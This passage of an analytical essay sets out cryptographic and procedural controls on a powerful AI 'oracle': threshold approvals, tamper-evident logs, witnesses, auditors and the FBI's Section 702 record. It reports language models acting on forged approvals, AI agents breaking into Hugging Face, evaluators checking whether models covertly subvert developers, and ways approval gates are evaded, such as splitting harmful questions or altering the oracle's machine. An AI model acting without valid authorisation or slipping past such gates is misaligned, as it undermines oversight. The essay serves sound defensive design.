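The new shares of holders 1, 2 and 3 give 3×15 − 3×14 + 2 = 5, the correct key. A thief who combined the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3 would get 3×10 − 3×2 + 2 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17, the wrong key.

Refreshing the shares also deals with approvers who leave. Shamir warns that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can't access it, which a company can hardly verify. If the remaining approvers refresh without the person who left, the old share no longer combines with their new ones. They must also erase their own old shares, because any three from the same edition still reveal the key. Refreshing can't help once a thief has three matching shares, because the thief then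 has the key. The group must make a new key, and the gate must stop accepting the old one.

Separate signatures make this simpler, because the gate's owner can remove an approver's key from the list and add another. Accountable schemes with more compact signatures also need refreshing. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, presents the first such schemes that can be refreshed without changing the public key or the threshold.

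### Three places to put the threshold

Approvers could sign the question before it reaches the oracle, decrypt the answer together, or unlock the model's weights. These checks can't replace one another, so a careful owner would probably want more than one.

Signing the question stops a lone operator from asking anything and stops anyone from changing the wording after approval. But the signature has to cover more than the wording. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of approvals among AI agents, describes a check that ties each approval to a particular action, object, version and period of validity, and counts repeated signatures from one signer only once. An oracle's gate would need something similar, or an operator could resubmit in June a question approved in March. The signature should also cover any attached documents and the conversation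 so far, since an approver can't judge "now do the same for the second one" without them. And it should limit how much computing the oracle may spend on the answer. Signing does not protect against an answer that is more dangerous than the question suggested.

To control the answer, the machine that runs the oracle can encrypt it under a public key whose private key, s, is split among the approvers. NIST (2025) lists decryption, along with signing and key generation, among the operations that several parties can perform on a shared key. In one common method, the machine picks a random number k, encrypts the answer with a key derived from k·s·B, and attaches k·B. Each of three holders multiplies k·B by their own share of s. Multiplying the three results by 3, −3 and 1 and adding them gives s·k·B, which lets the holders decrypt the answer without anyone assembling s.

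Joint decryption is stronger than a signature in one respect. A gate with altered software could open without a signature, but an operator who obtains the encrypted answer still can't read it without the approvers' help. However, joint decryption needs no gate, so three dishonest key holders with a copy of an encrypted answer could decrypt it at home, and no log would show it. Approvers who want to judge an answer before releasing it must first decrypt it for themselves, and any one of them could then leak it. Encryption also doesn't stop someone who controls the machine from copying the answer before the machine encrypts it.

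A threshold on the weights controls whether the oracle can run at all. If the stored file is encrypted and each approver holds a share of the key, a stolen backup is useless, and one administrator can't start a second copy on a spare server. This gives little control over individual questions, because once unlocked, the model stays available until someone shuts the machine down. The method that protects signing keys doesn't work here either, because FROST never needs the whole key, while a running model needs readable weights. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, could in principle avoid the need for readable weights, and some of the proposals to NIST combine it with thresholds. It is still far too slow for a large AI model. Secure hardware that hides a machine's memory from its owner is a more practical, though imperfect, defence.

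### What a valid approval proves

If the mathematics is sound, a valid 3-of-5 approval proves that someone used three of the five keys on that exact text, but not that three people took part, since approvers can lend their devices or leave them all with the same assistant. The proof against forgery assumes that an attacker controls fewer than t holders, and whether that is true depends on who the holders are and how they keep their shares.

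The signature also doesn't show that the approvers understood what they signed. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing, but leave the content of the check to each application. For a payment, software can confirm that the message is a valid transaction. For a question to an oracle, an approver's device should at least show the whole question and calculate the hash itself. If the operator's computer supplied the hash, the approvers might read one question and sign another.

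A threshold signature doesn't show whether approvers were pressured or whether any refused. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an operator turned down by two approvers can go to the other three, and the signature will look the same as if nobody had objected. A gate that lets a single objector block a question therefore has to count refusals as well as approvals, which a threshold signature alone doesn't do.

All of this assumes that the gate enforces the rule. There is some experimental evidence on this, although it concerns AI agents and not human operators. Zhu and colleagues gave language models tasks, such as reimbursing an expense, that they were supposed to carry out only with valid approval. In one experiment with 48 tasks, the approvals came with invalid proofs. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested the action anyway in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials in which the claimed approval was false.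 GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. A separate program checked the proofs first. Its rule was to reject every invalid proof, so it carried out none of the requests. Still, the models' results are a good reason to have a separate program, and not the oracle, check whether the operator has permission.

The same program could not stop a false claim that came with a valid proof. In another experiment, with 80 tasks, Zhu and colleagues supplied approvals from signers whom an attacker had compromised. No false claim went through when there were too few compromised signers to satisfy the rule, and every false claim went through when there were enough. Llama was the only model tested, because the other candidates had failed a preliminary test that partly depended on their behavior. Because of this selection, and because the tasks were synthetic, the result illustrates how the mechanism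 works but doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

Approval can even do harm by encouraging unwarranted trust. In a smaller experiment, Claude and Nemotron were over 30 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim carried authenticated approval from someone with delegated authority. The increase was about the same for true and false claims. People may not react the same way, but an approver who sees two colleagues' signatures on a question may well read it less carefully. To guard against this, each approver's device could hide the other signatures until that approver has decided.

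Zhu and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if every protected action passes through the check, a property security engineers call complete mediation. The researchers could assume this in their experiments, but an oracle's owner would have to ensure it.

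## Tamper-evident logs of questions and answers

Signatures on a question help an investigator only if the company still has them, and a company that has misused its oracle has a motive to destroy them. Whoever administers the computer can edit an ordinary log file, but a tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect the edit.

### From a chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The company keeping the log hashes the first question, then hashes each new question together with the previous hash, so each hash depends on every question up to that point. Suppose a regulator writes down the hash at question 500, and the company later rewords question 3. Every hash from the third onward changes, so the company can no longer produce a log that matches the regulator's note. Deleting question 3 or swapping it with question 4 has the same effect.

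Checking a hash chain is slow, because proving that question 3 is in it means working through every later link. Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million would take about 800 MB of data. They replaced the chain with a tree, and their prototype's proofs took 3 KB.

In a Merkle tree, the keeper hashes the entries one by one, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. With eight questions the tree looks like this:

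| Each hash covers | Hashes |
|---|---|
| All eight questions | root |
| Four questions | h1234, h5678 |
| Two questions | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| One question | h1 to h8 |

The root is the summary that outsiders keep. To prove that question 3 is in the log, the keeper sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. This is an inclusion proof, and a regulator who has the question and the root checks it as follows:

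1. Hash question 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the root.

The regulator never sees the other seven questions. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An oracle that answers 300 questions a day would take more than nine years to fill such a log. A working system also sends other data with the hashes, which is presumably why the prototype's proofs were larger.

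The regulator also needs to know that today's log contains last week's unchanged, with any new entries added at the end. Suppose the log held six questions on Monday and holds eight on Friday. Monday's root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The keeper sends h1234, h56 and h78. The regulator can recompute Monday's root from the first two and Friday's root from all three. If both match, the first six questions are unchanged. If the company had altered question 2, it could not have found three hashes that pass both checks. For a million entries, this consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

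Tamper-evident logs are also fast enough. Crosby and Wallach logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, far more than an oracle with human approvers would need.

### Two versions of one log

These proofs don't protect anyone from a keeper who runs two logs. A company could show its regulator a log without question 5 and show its approvers a log that includes it. Both logs would only ever add entries, so the regulator and the approvers would each receive valid proofs.

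Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this type, has the same weakness. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers, and an impostor who obtains a certificate for a site can pose as that site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where site owners can spot certificates they never ordered. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, warns that a misbehaving log can show different views of itself to different people. It concludes that users must treat each log as "a trusted third party" until a separate mechanism removes the need.

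The proposed check is for people to compare roots. The keeper signs each root along with the number of entries it covers. If the regulator and an approver hold different signed roots for the same number of entries, they have proof of cheating that the keeper can't deny. If the numbers differ, they can ask for a consistency proof, which a keeper with two logs can't supply. Such a keeper therefore avoids detection only if the regulator and the approver never compare roots.

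A witness is an outside party that regularly does this comparing. Before signing a new root, it demands proof that the root extends the last one it signed. It needs to store only a few dozen bytes and never sees a question, so a university or a rival laboratory could serve as a witness without learning any secrets. If the gate accepts any root signed by three of five witnesses, the keeper needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting roots accepted, because any two groups of three drawn from the five share at least one member. If the gate requires four signatures, the keeper needs three dishonest witnesses, but any two absent witnesses can stop the oracle.

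### Questions that never reach the log

A tamper-evident log does not prevent the company from wiping its disks, and Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying records in its own custody. Witnesses who hold only the roots could then prove that 41,000 entries had existed, but not what any of them contained, so somebody outside the company also needs a copy of the entries.

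A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. The hashes protect only the entries that someone submitted, and a question that nobody submitted leaves no gap in the tree. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) design a public ledger for secret court orders and concede that no technology alone can make a log correspond to real events. Crosby and Wallach's design depends on whoever submits an entry being honest at the moment of submission, though not afterwards. Operators who log their own questions can leave out improper ones, so the gate should do the logging.

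The remedy is to release an answer only after its entry is in the log. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to submit them all. An oracle's gate could likewise hold each answer until enough witnesses have signed a root that includes the entry. Certificate Transparency is looser. A log may return a signed promise to add the certificate within a set period, and a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that period before anyone could find it. This delay is tolerable for websites because an authority can revoke a certificate. An answer can't be withdrawn once an operator has read it, so the gate should require an inclusion proof, not a promise.

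Encryption can enforce the rule. The machine that runs the oracle would encrypt each answer under the approvers' shared key, then encrypt the result again under a key shared among the witnesses. The witnesses would remove their layer only after checking the log entry, and the approvers' layer would still keep them from reading the answer. Three dishonest approvers who wanted to decrypt an unlogged answer would need four witnesses to help them. Someone with a second copy of the weights could still get answers without logging anything.

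### A record of everyone's plans

A log that works perfectly is also dangerous because someone could steal it. A drug company's questions reveal what it hopes to sell in five years, and a defence ministry's reveal which weaknesses worry it. The log would also contain every dangerous answer that the approvers had released for a good reason, and a thief could read them all without using the oracle. Certificate Transparency has a mild form of this problem, since its logs disclose website names that the owners might have preferred to keep private, and attackers can use them to choose targets.

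Publishing only hashes can still reveal a question, because someone who suspects that a bank asked about buying a certain rival can hash the likely wordings and look for a match. A cryptographic commitment avoids this. As Frankle and colleagues define it, a commitment reveals nothing about its content, but its maker can later open it and prove what the content was.

One well-known type, the Pedersen commitment, uses the same curve arithmetic as the approvers' keys. The gate turns the question's hash into a number m, picks a random number r, and publishes m·B + r·D, where B and D are fixed public points. For every other possible m, some value of r gives the same result, so the published value reveals nothing about the question, even to a rival with unlimited computing power. The guarantee that the gate can't later claim to have logged a different question is weaker. It holds only while nobody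 knows the number d for which D = d·B, and a large quantum computer could find d.

The full text must still be stored so that an investigator can read it. The gate can encrypt it under a key split among, say, a regulator, a court and an outside auditor, any two of whom could decrypt an entry together. The approvers should not hold shares of the key, since they may be the people under investigation.

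Frankle and colleagues addressed a similar conflict between secrecy and oversight in American courts, where judges issue secret orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts often forget their sealed orders, so temporary secrets become permanent. In Frankle and colleagues' proposed system, the judge posts a commitment to each order and the date its seal expires. The police agency posts a commitment to its request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Anyone can then see when a seal has expired and ask for the document, or notice a request that has no matching order. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for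 forging judges' signatures over about a year to spy on a love interest. Under the proposed system, a forger would also need a judge's signing key.

In the same way, an oracle's gate could prove that it passed on exactly the question the approvers signed and that the answer stayed within the computing limit, but such a proof cannot show that the question was harmless.

The courts could also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. A judge with 7 orders would pick twelve random numbers that add up to 7 and send one to each of twelve appeal courts. Each appeal court would add up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the twelve sums would add up to the national total. The individual figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts' servers is uncompromised. Several companies with oracles could use the same method to publish how many questions about pathogens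 they had answered between them. With only two companies, each could work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total.

Even a bare commitment reveals some information. Frankle and colleagues note that in a quiet district, the mere fact that a judge has approved surveillance might alert a criminal gang. Forty entries from a defence ministry at three in the morning would be just as revealing. To hide such patterns, the gate could post a fixed number of entries every hour and fill unused places with blanks, but answers would then have to wait for a place.

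The comparison with the courts has limits. Frankle and colleagues assume that judges follow the procedure, and they rely on the agency and the company to report each other's lapses. In a company that runs an oracle, the operator, the approvers and the gate's engineers may all have the same employer. If an agency and a company collude to log nothing, the researchers' last resort is for a trial judge to ask for the paperwork when the data is presented as evidence, but a plotter has no reason to present an oracle's advice in court. The design was also still a proof of concept when it was published. MIT CSAIL (2018) reported Smith's hope that court administrators would embrace it once it "becomes reality".

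### Who reads the log

Witnesses check hashes, which a computer can do quickly, but they don't read the entries. Laurie and colleagues stress that their logs don't detect bad certificates by themselves and rely on interested parties to look for them. This works for websites because owners can search for their own domain names. The intended victims of a coup don't know to look, and they have no particular word to search for. So somebody has to pay people to read an oracle's log.

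An oracle's log may be far too long for people to read. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' findings often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. People reading an oracle's log would have the same problem every week, with harder material.

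Labels can reduce the load. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the keeper labels entries and carries the labels up the tree, so a reader can ask for every entry with a certain label and get proof that none was left out. The keeper can also delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would keep the archive of dangerous answers small. A search can miss falsely labelled entries, just as the checks at Minot failed because of a false work document, so readers would have to sample the unlabelled entries too.

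The readers could work for the company, the government or an independent auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) favour independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, including governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. They want audits to cover AI that a company uses internally, and they include intentional misuse among the risks to examine. The public would get a summarized or redacted report, while the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would see the full version. For an oracle, giving the executives the full report is risky because it may concern their own questions. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that their highest level of assurance, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, is not yet feasible.

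The access that companies grant today falls well short of this. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups that would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The newsletter thezvi reproduces many of the terms, and Mother Jones adds others:

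| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; narrower than METR's own proposal |
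| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports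 that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches the evaluators, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

None of the four published scopes covers what OpenAI's own staff ask its models. Apollo will look at evidence from internal use, but only to find out whether the models attempted subversion. If a researcher or an executive used a model to plan something harmful and the model complied, that would not be subversion. An evaluator might find such a case in the monitoring records, but would have no mandate to pursue it, and OpenAI could ask to redact the evidence. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired,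 ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration, say that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. They have a grievance, but their dismissal may also discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

The people who read an oracle's logs would need the right to choose which entries to open without asking the operator, and someone outside the company to report to.

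### One question from request to review

Suppose an engineer at an electricity company wants to know which of a city's substations to repair first. A panel has approved her project to replace old transformers, but marked it as risky because a saboteur would want the same list. The gate needs consent from three of five approvers, any one of whom can block a question, and signatures from four of five witnesses.

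1. **Request.** The engineer's computer sends the gate her question, the attached maps, the conversation so far, the project's number and a limit on computing.
2. **Approval.** Each approver's device displays all of this, calculates the hash itself and hides the other approvers' decisions. The approvers judge whether the question belongs to the project. Three of them sign, each with a separate key, and the gate waits an hour in case another refuses. It logs any refusal, so that the engineer can't quietly try the same question again when different approvers are on duty.
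3. **First log entry.** The gate posts a commitment to the question and stores the full text and the signatures in encrypted form. Four witnesses check that the new root extends the old one, and sign it.
4. **Answer.** The oracle's machine checks the approvals, the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures before it starts work. It encrypts the finished answer in two layers.
5. **Second log entry.** The gate logs the hash of the encrypted answer and the amount of computing used. The witnesses sign the new root and remove their layer. If a question still has no second entry after a day, either something has broken or the answer has left by another route.
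6. **Release.** Because the project is risky, three approvers decrypt the answer together and read it before the engineer does. For a routine project, each approver's device could send its part of the decryption straight to her computer, which would combine the parts, and no approver would see the answer.
7. **Review.** Two months later the regulator and the court open all the entries from the project. Their reader sees every question in order, including some that no single approver saw because they came up on different days, and the signatures show who approved each one.

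The cryptography would take seconds, so nearly all the delay would come from the people in steps 2 and 6. Much of the protection depends on the machine in step 4, which the owner's engineers maintain. If they altered it to skip its checks and leave the answer unencrypted, the engineer could have her list within minutes without the approvers or witnesses knowing.

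## Whether approvers can judge a question

Three approvers let the engineer have the list of substations because they decided that her question belonged to her project. They could be right about that and still be helping a saboteur. If approvers can't tell a harmful question from a harmless one, their signatures don't show that the question is safe. They will find this hardest when a harmful plan is split across several questions, when a harmless-looking question has a dangerous answer, and when the same answer would help both attackers and defenders.

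### Plans in innocent pieces

An operator who wants something harmful does not have to ask for it directly. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking how to modify a virus so that the immune system fails to detect it, which is clearly harmful. But a biology student might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize, and the answer contains some of the same information. In a decomposition attack, someone breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones like the student's.

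Political plans may be even easier to break up. Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup are continuous with legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern of misuse may show only over many sessions. An aide to a head of state might ask in March which regiments are based within two hours of the capital, in May how the courts have treated emergency decrees, and in July how a national broadcaster stays on air when its staff are absent. Army planners, lawyers and emergency officials routinely ask such questions.

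An approver could catch the aide only by seeing the questions together. Each approver's device could show all of the operator's earlier questions, but a careful plotter would spread the questions among accomplices and projects. Forethought therefore wants AI developers to refuse harmful requests immediately and also to review logged patterns of use later, along with the user's role and duties. A reviewer who knew that the aide's job is to keep the president's diary would have reason to question why the aide asked about regiments.

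A plotter who splits a question still needs someone to put the answers together. An oracle's advice would be most valuable at that step, but a request to combine the three answers into one plan looks far more suspicious than any of the separate questions. The plotter could give the answers to an ordinary AI outside the gate, but it would presumably do the job less well. So approvers should be most careful with questions that ask the oracle to combine earlier answers or choose between them.

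### Harmless questions with dangerous answers

Suppose a vaccine manufacturer asks the oracle why its vaccine protects some patients less well than others. The oracle's answer might describe a small change to the virus that would defeat the vaccine altogether. No approver could have foreseen that answer from the question, and the manufacturer may not have wanted to know it.

Wybitul's proposal deals with this by checking the model's output as well as the user's identity. The system sorts the output into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and stops the output if the user lacks the credentials for that category. An oracle's gate could similarly send any answer that falls into a risky category to the approvers, even if the project was labeled routine.

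Some of an oracle's best answers will still contain steps that none of the approvers can follow. Refusing all such answers would lose much of the oracle's benefit, but releasing them on trust would provide no check. Software can verify a mathematical proof and engineers can test a design, but these tests show only that an answer is correct, so a working recipe for nerve gas would pass them.

### Questions that help attackers and defenders

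Forethought points out that defensive uses of AI can look very similar to offensive ones. For example, a person must find a flaw in a computer program before either repairing or exploiting it. Wybitul concludes more generally that any system judging requests only by their content will always refuse some legitimate users and let some harmful requests through. He proposes verifying who is asking, for instance by having an institution confirm that a user works there.

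Checking credentials with a person's institution is sensible protection against strangers, but an oracle's operators will usually have excellent credentials. The worry is a company's chief executive or a general, whose institution would confirm that they work there.

Controlling who receives the answer might work better. If an operator asks for flaws in a hospital's software, the gate could send the list to the operator, the hospital and the software's maker at the same time. An honest operator would lose almost nothing, but an attacker would have to act before the flaws were fixed. Many questions have no obvious defender to notify, however. If an operator asks for a clever argument for emergency powers, for example, nobody is responsible for protecting parliament against it.

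### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

The closest record of people approving questions comes from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. This also sweeps in messages that Americans send to those foreigners. FBI staff can search the collection for a name, phone number or email address, including an American's. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to find it, and rest on specific facts that make success reasonably likely.

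The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that reviewers noticed few problems until about 2016, when improper searches began to rise sharply, often because staff misunderstood the standard. Staff could also run many searches as one batch, so a single bad term could make many of them improper. The encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations* mentions more than 70,000 searches in March 2017 connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the Section 702 programme, found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, were inconsistent with the law and the constitution.

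The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring staff to write down a reason for each search for an American. This did not fix the problem, because nobody had to read the reason before the search ran. The encyclopedia entry puts the peak between late 2020 and early 2021, and counts more than 278,000 improper searches. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, advocacy groups say those affected in recent years included protesters on the left and right, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one campaign.

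In 2021 and 2022 the FBI began requiring prior approval for certain sensitive searches, retrained its staff and altered its search systems. In 2023 it added escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. A law of April 2024 then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also barred political appointees from approving certain sensitive searches. The FBI went further and let only lawyers approve searches for Americans, and DOJ OIG notes that compliance improved afterwards.

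The number of searches fell as follows:

| Year | Searches for Americans | Different terms searched | New checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | – | Prior approval for sensitive searches (2021–22) |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 | Staff must opt in to searching Section 702 data |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 | Escalating penalties |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 | Prior approval for every search for an American |
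| 2025 | – | 7,413 | – |

The counts of searches come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues that judges should approve such searches. The number of terms for 2022 comes from a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The numbers for later years come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) by ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. Ten searches for the same email address count as only one term, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

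The largest fall in FBI searches of Section 702 data, from 3.4 million to about 200,000, came when the FBI changed a default. Staff had previously searched the data unless they opted out, and Just Security attributes the fall to a switch to opting in. An oracle's designers could similarly require operators to request its more dangerous abilities. The next big fall, of 90% in 2024, coincided with prior approval. But the FBI was also auditing, training and punishing people by then, so nobody can say how much of that fall was due to approval.

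### Two readings of the FBI's record

Compliance has improved a great deal among the searches that reviewers examined. HSToday carried the FBI's announcement that 96% of searches complied after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, an improvement of 14% on the first audit. That implies that about one search in six had previously broken the rules. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) gives the rate after the 2024 law as 98.6% and reports that most of the remaining errors were administrative slips such as typing mistakes. The government's fact sheet of March 2026 gives 98.9%. FBI director Kash Patel has claimed "over 99 percent", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

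Critics reply that these rates leave out some searches. According to Just Security, Justice Department lawyers learned in August 2024 of an "advanced filter function" in an FBI system. Staff who had pulled up a foreign target's messages could pick a name from a list of people in contact with the target and read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so staff probably did not get approval or record a reason, and the Justice Department did not audit the practice. The tool stayed in use until early 2025. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute that also wants warrants, adds that the court reportedly found another such tool in March 2026. The government has not published the court's ruling.

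Just Security is right that nobody knows the true totals for 2024 and 2025. This doesn't show that the lawyers approved bad searches, though, and 98.9% is probably a fair figure for the searches they reviewed. The lesson of the filter for an oracle's designers is that the gate should treat clicking on a suggested follow-up, or opening another part of a long answer, as a question, because these actions also get new information out of the oracle.

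The critics also want a judge to approve searches because the FBI should not police itself. Outside approvers would be more independent, but they would still depend on what the applicant tells them. The FBI already needs a warrant from the surveillance court to wiretap someone inside the United States. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reported that the inspector general found problems in all 29 applications he sampled. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter, answers this sort of evidence with the good point that the errors came to light because there were sworn applications to check. An oracle's approvers should likewise make operators sign a statement of the facts behind a request, so that an auditor can check them later.

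The strict rules may also have deterred some proper searches. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that they were very concerned about missing threats because staff had stopped running searches they should run. Just Security quotes the term "audit fatigue" for this reluctance. Staff disliked the paperwork and feared punishment if a search turned out to lack a sufficient reason. Operators of an oracle would probably react the same way, so a refused question should carry no penalty unless the operator lied about it.

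The law has since lapsed. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported in June that Congress had failed to agree even on a temporary extension. The surveillance court had already renewed the programme for a year on 17 March, so it can continue until March 2027, according to The American Prospect (2026). *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, says the House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take up the bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, pressing in late November for renewal before the new Congress meets. The court approves the search rules along with the programme, so they presumably still apply.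 Even so, a legislature that sets an end date for an oracle's approval rules should make access to the oracle end on the same day.

Most of the FBI's improper searches seem to have come from people who misunderstood a rule or carelessly ran a batch of searches, and trained lawyers applying a written standard can catch those mistakes. Lawyers can still disagree about such a standard, as those at the FBI and the Justice Department did, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). The record offers little evidence on whether lawyers can catch a plotter who understands the rules and invents a plausible reason. An FBI lawyer also has an easier job than an oracle's approver, since the danger of searching for a name or phone number depends only on who is searching and why.

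### Five minutes a question

The FBI's 7,413 terms in 2025 come to about 20 a day. An oracle that a large company uses for everything might receive 10,000 questions a day. If two approvers each spend five minutes on every question, the work takes about 1,667 hours a day, or 208 people working eight hours each. Since people work perhaps 220 days a year and the oracle runs every day, the company would need about 346 approvers. For a small oracle that receives 300 questions a day, three approvers spending five minutes each per question would need 75 hours a day, which nine or ten people could cover in eight-hour shifts.

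A large staff of approvers also makes it harder to catch a plan split across several questions. If the gate picks two of 208 approvers at random for each question, the chance that the same person sees two related questions is less than 2%. Giving each project its own small group of approvers would help, but they would get to know the operators and might become reluctant to refuse them.

False alarms add to the problem. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is harmful and that approvers wrongly suspect one innocent question in a hundred. They would then raise about a hundred false alarms for every harmful question. Somebody has to investigate all of them, and after a few months of being mostly wrong, the approvers will probably become slower to object.

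### Approving something larger than a question

Some things take less work to approve than individual questions. The figures below are invented, except for the 10,000 questions a day, but they illustrate how much the choice of what to approve matters.

| What people approve | Assumptions | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every question | Two approvers, five minutes each | 1,667 |
| Each project's purpose | 500 projects a year, three people for four hours each | 16 |
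| Requests to exceed a budget | 20 requests a day, two approvers, 15 minutes each | 10 |
| Questions in a risky tier | 1% of questions, two approvers, 30 minutes each, and a five-minute check of 1% of the rest | 108 |

The Section 702 programme itself relies on approving purposes. According to ODNI, the surveillance court approves broad categories of intelligence, such as counterterrorism and foreign governments, for up to a year at a time, and officials then choose individual targets within them. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, and the court issued only three orders. In February 2025 the court rejected a new counternarcotics category, then approved a revised version in April after two agencies tightened their rules about Americans. Approving categories saves judges' time, but a category as wide as "foreign governments" excludes very little. The FBI's batch searches were also risky, because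 one justification covered many searches and one mistake affected all of them. The 2024 law and FBI policy now require a lawyer's approval for every batch, however small.

A budget limits the number of questions a project may ask or the computing power it may use. It helps against plans split across many questions, because splitting uses up the budget. Honest researchers will sometimes run out too, and their request for more is a good time for the approvers to review everything the project has asked so far. A budget does little against a plotter who needs only one very good answer.

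Risk tiers reserve close attention for dangerous subjects, but somebody has to decide which those are. Wybitul suggests starting with advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, and leaving everything else unrestricted. This is a reasonable list for a public chatbot, but it would leave almost every question the president's aide asked unrestricted. An oracle's list would need to include military deployments, emergency powers and the control of communications, even though lawyers and journalists have ordinary reasons to ask about all of them.

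An owner should probably combine these approaches. Every project would need an approved purpose and a budget, but only questions in the risky tier and those that ask the oracle to combine earlier answers would need individual approval. Somebody would also check a random sample of the other questions in case any were mislabelled, as the missiles at Minot were.

### Tired approvers

An approver who spends five minutes on each question gets through 96 in a day and about 21,000 in a year. If one question in 10,000 is harmful, that approver will see about two harmful ones a year. Approving without reading, as people often do with website cookie notices, would nearly always be the right decision, and an approver who does it faces no consequences until a harmful question gets through.

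The gate could counter this by planting test questions. If one question in 200 were a fake with a harmful purpose, each approver would see one about every two days, and the gate could measure how many they approved. It could give approvers who miss several a rest or fewer questions. But the tests would include only the kinds of harm their designers thought of, so a good score wouldn't show that an approver could spot a plan spread over five months.

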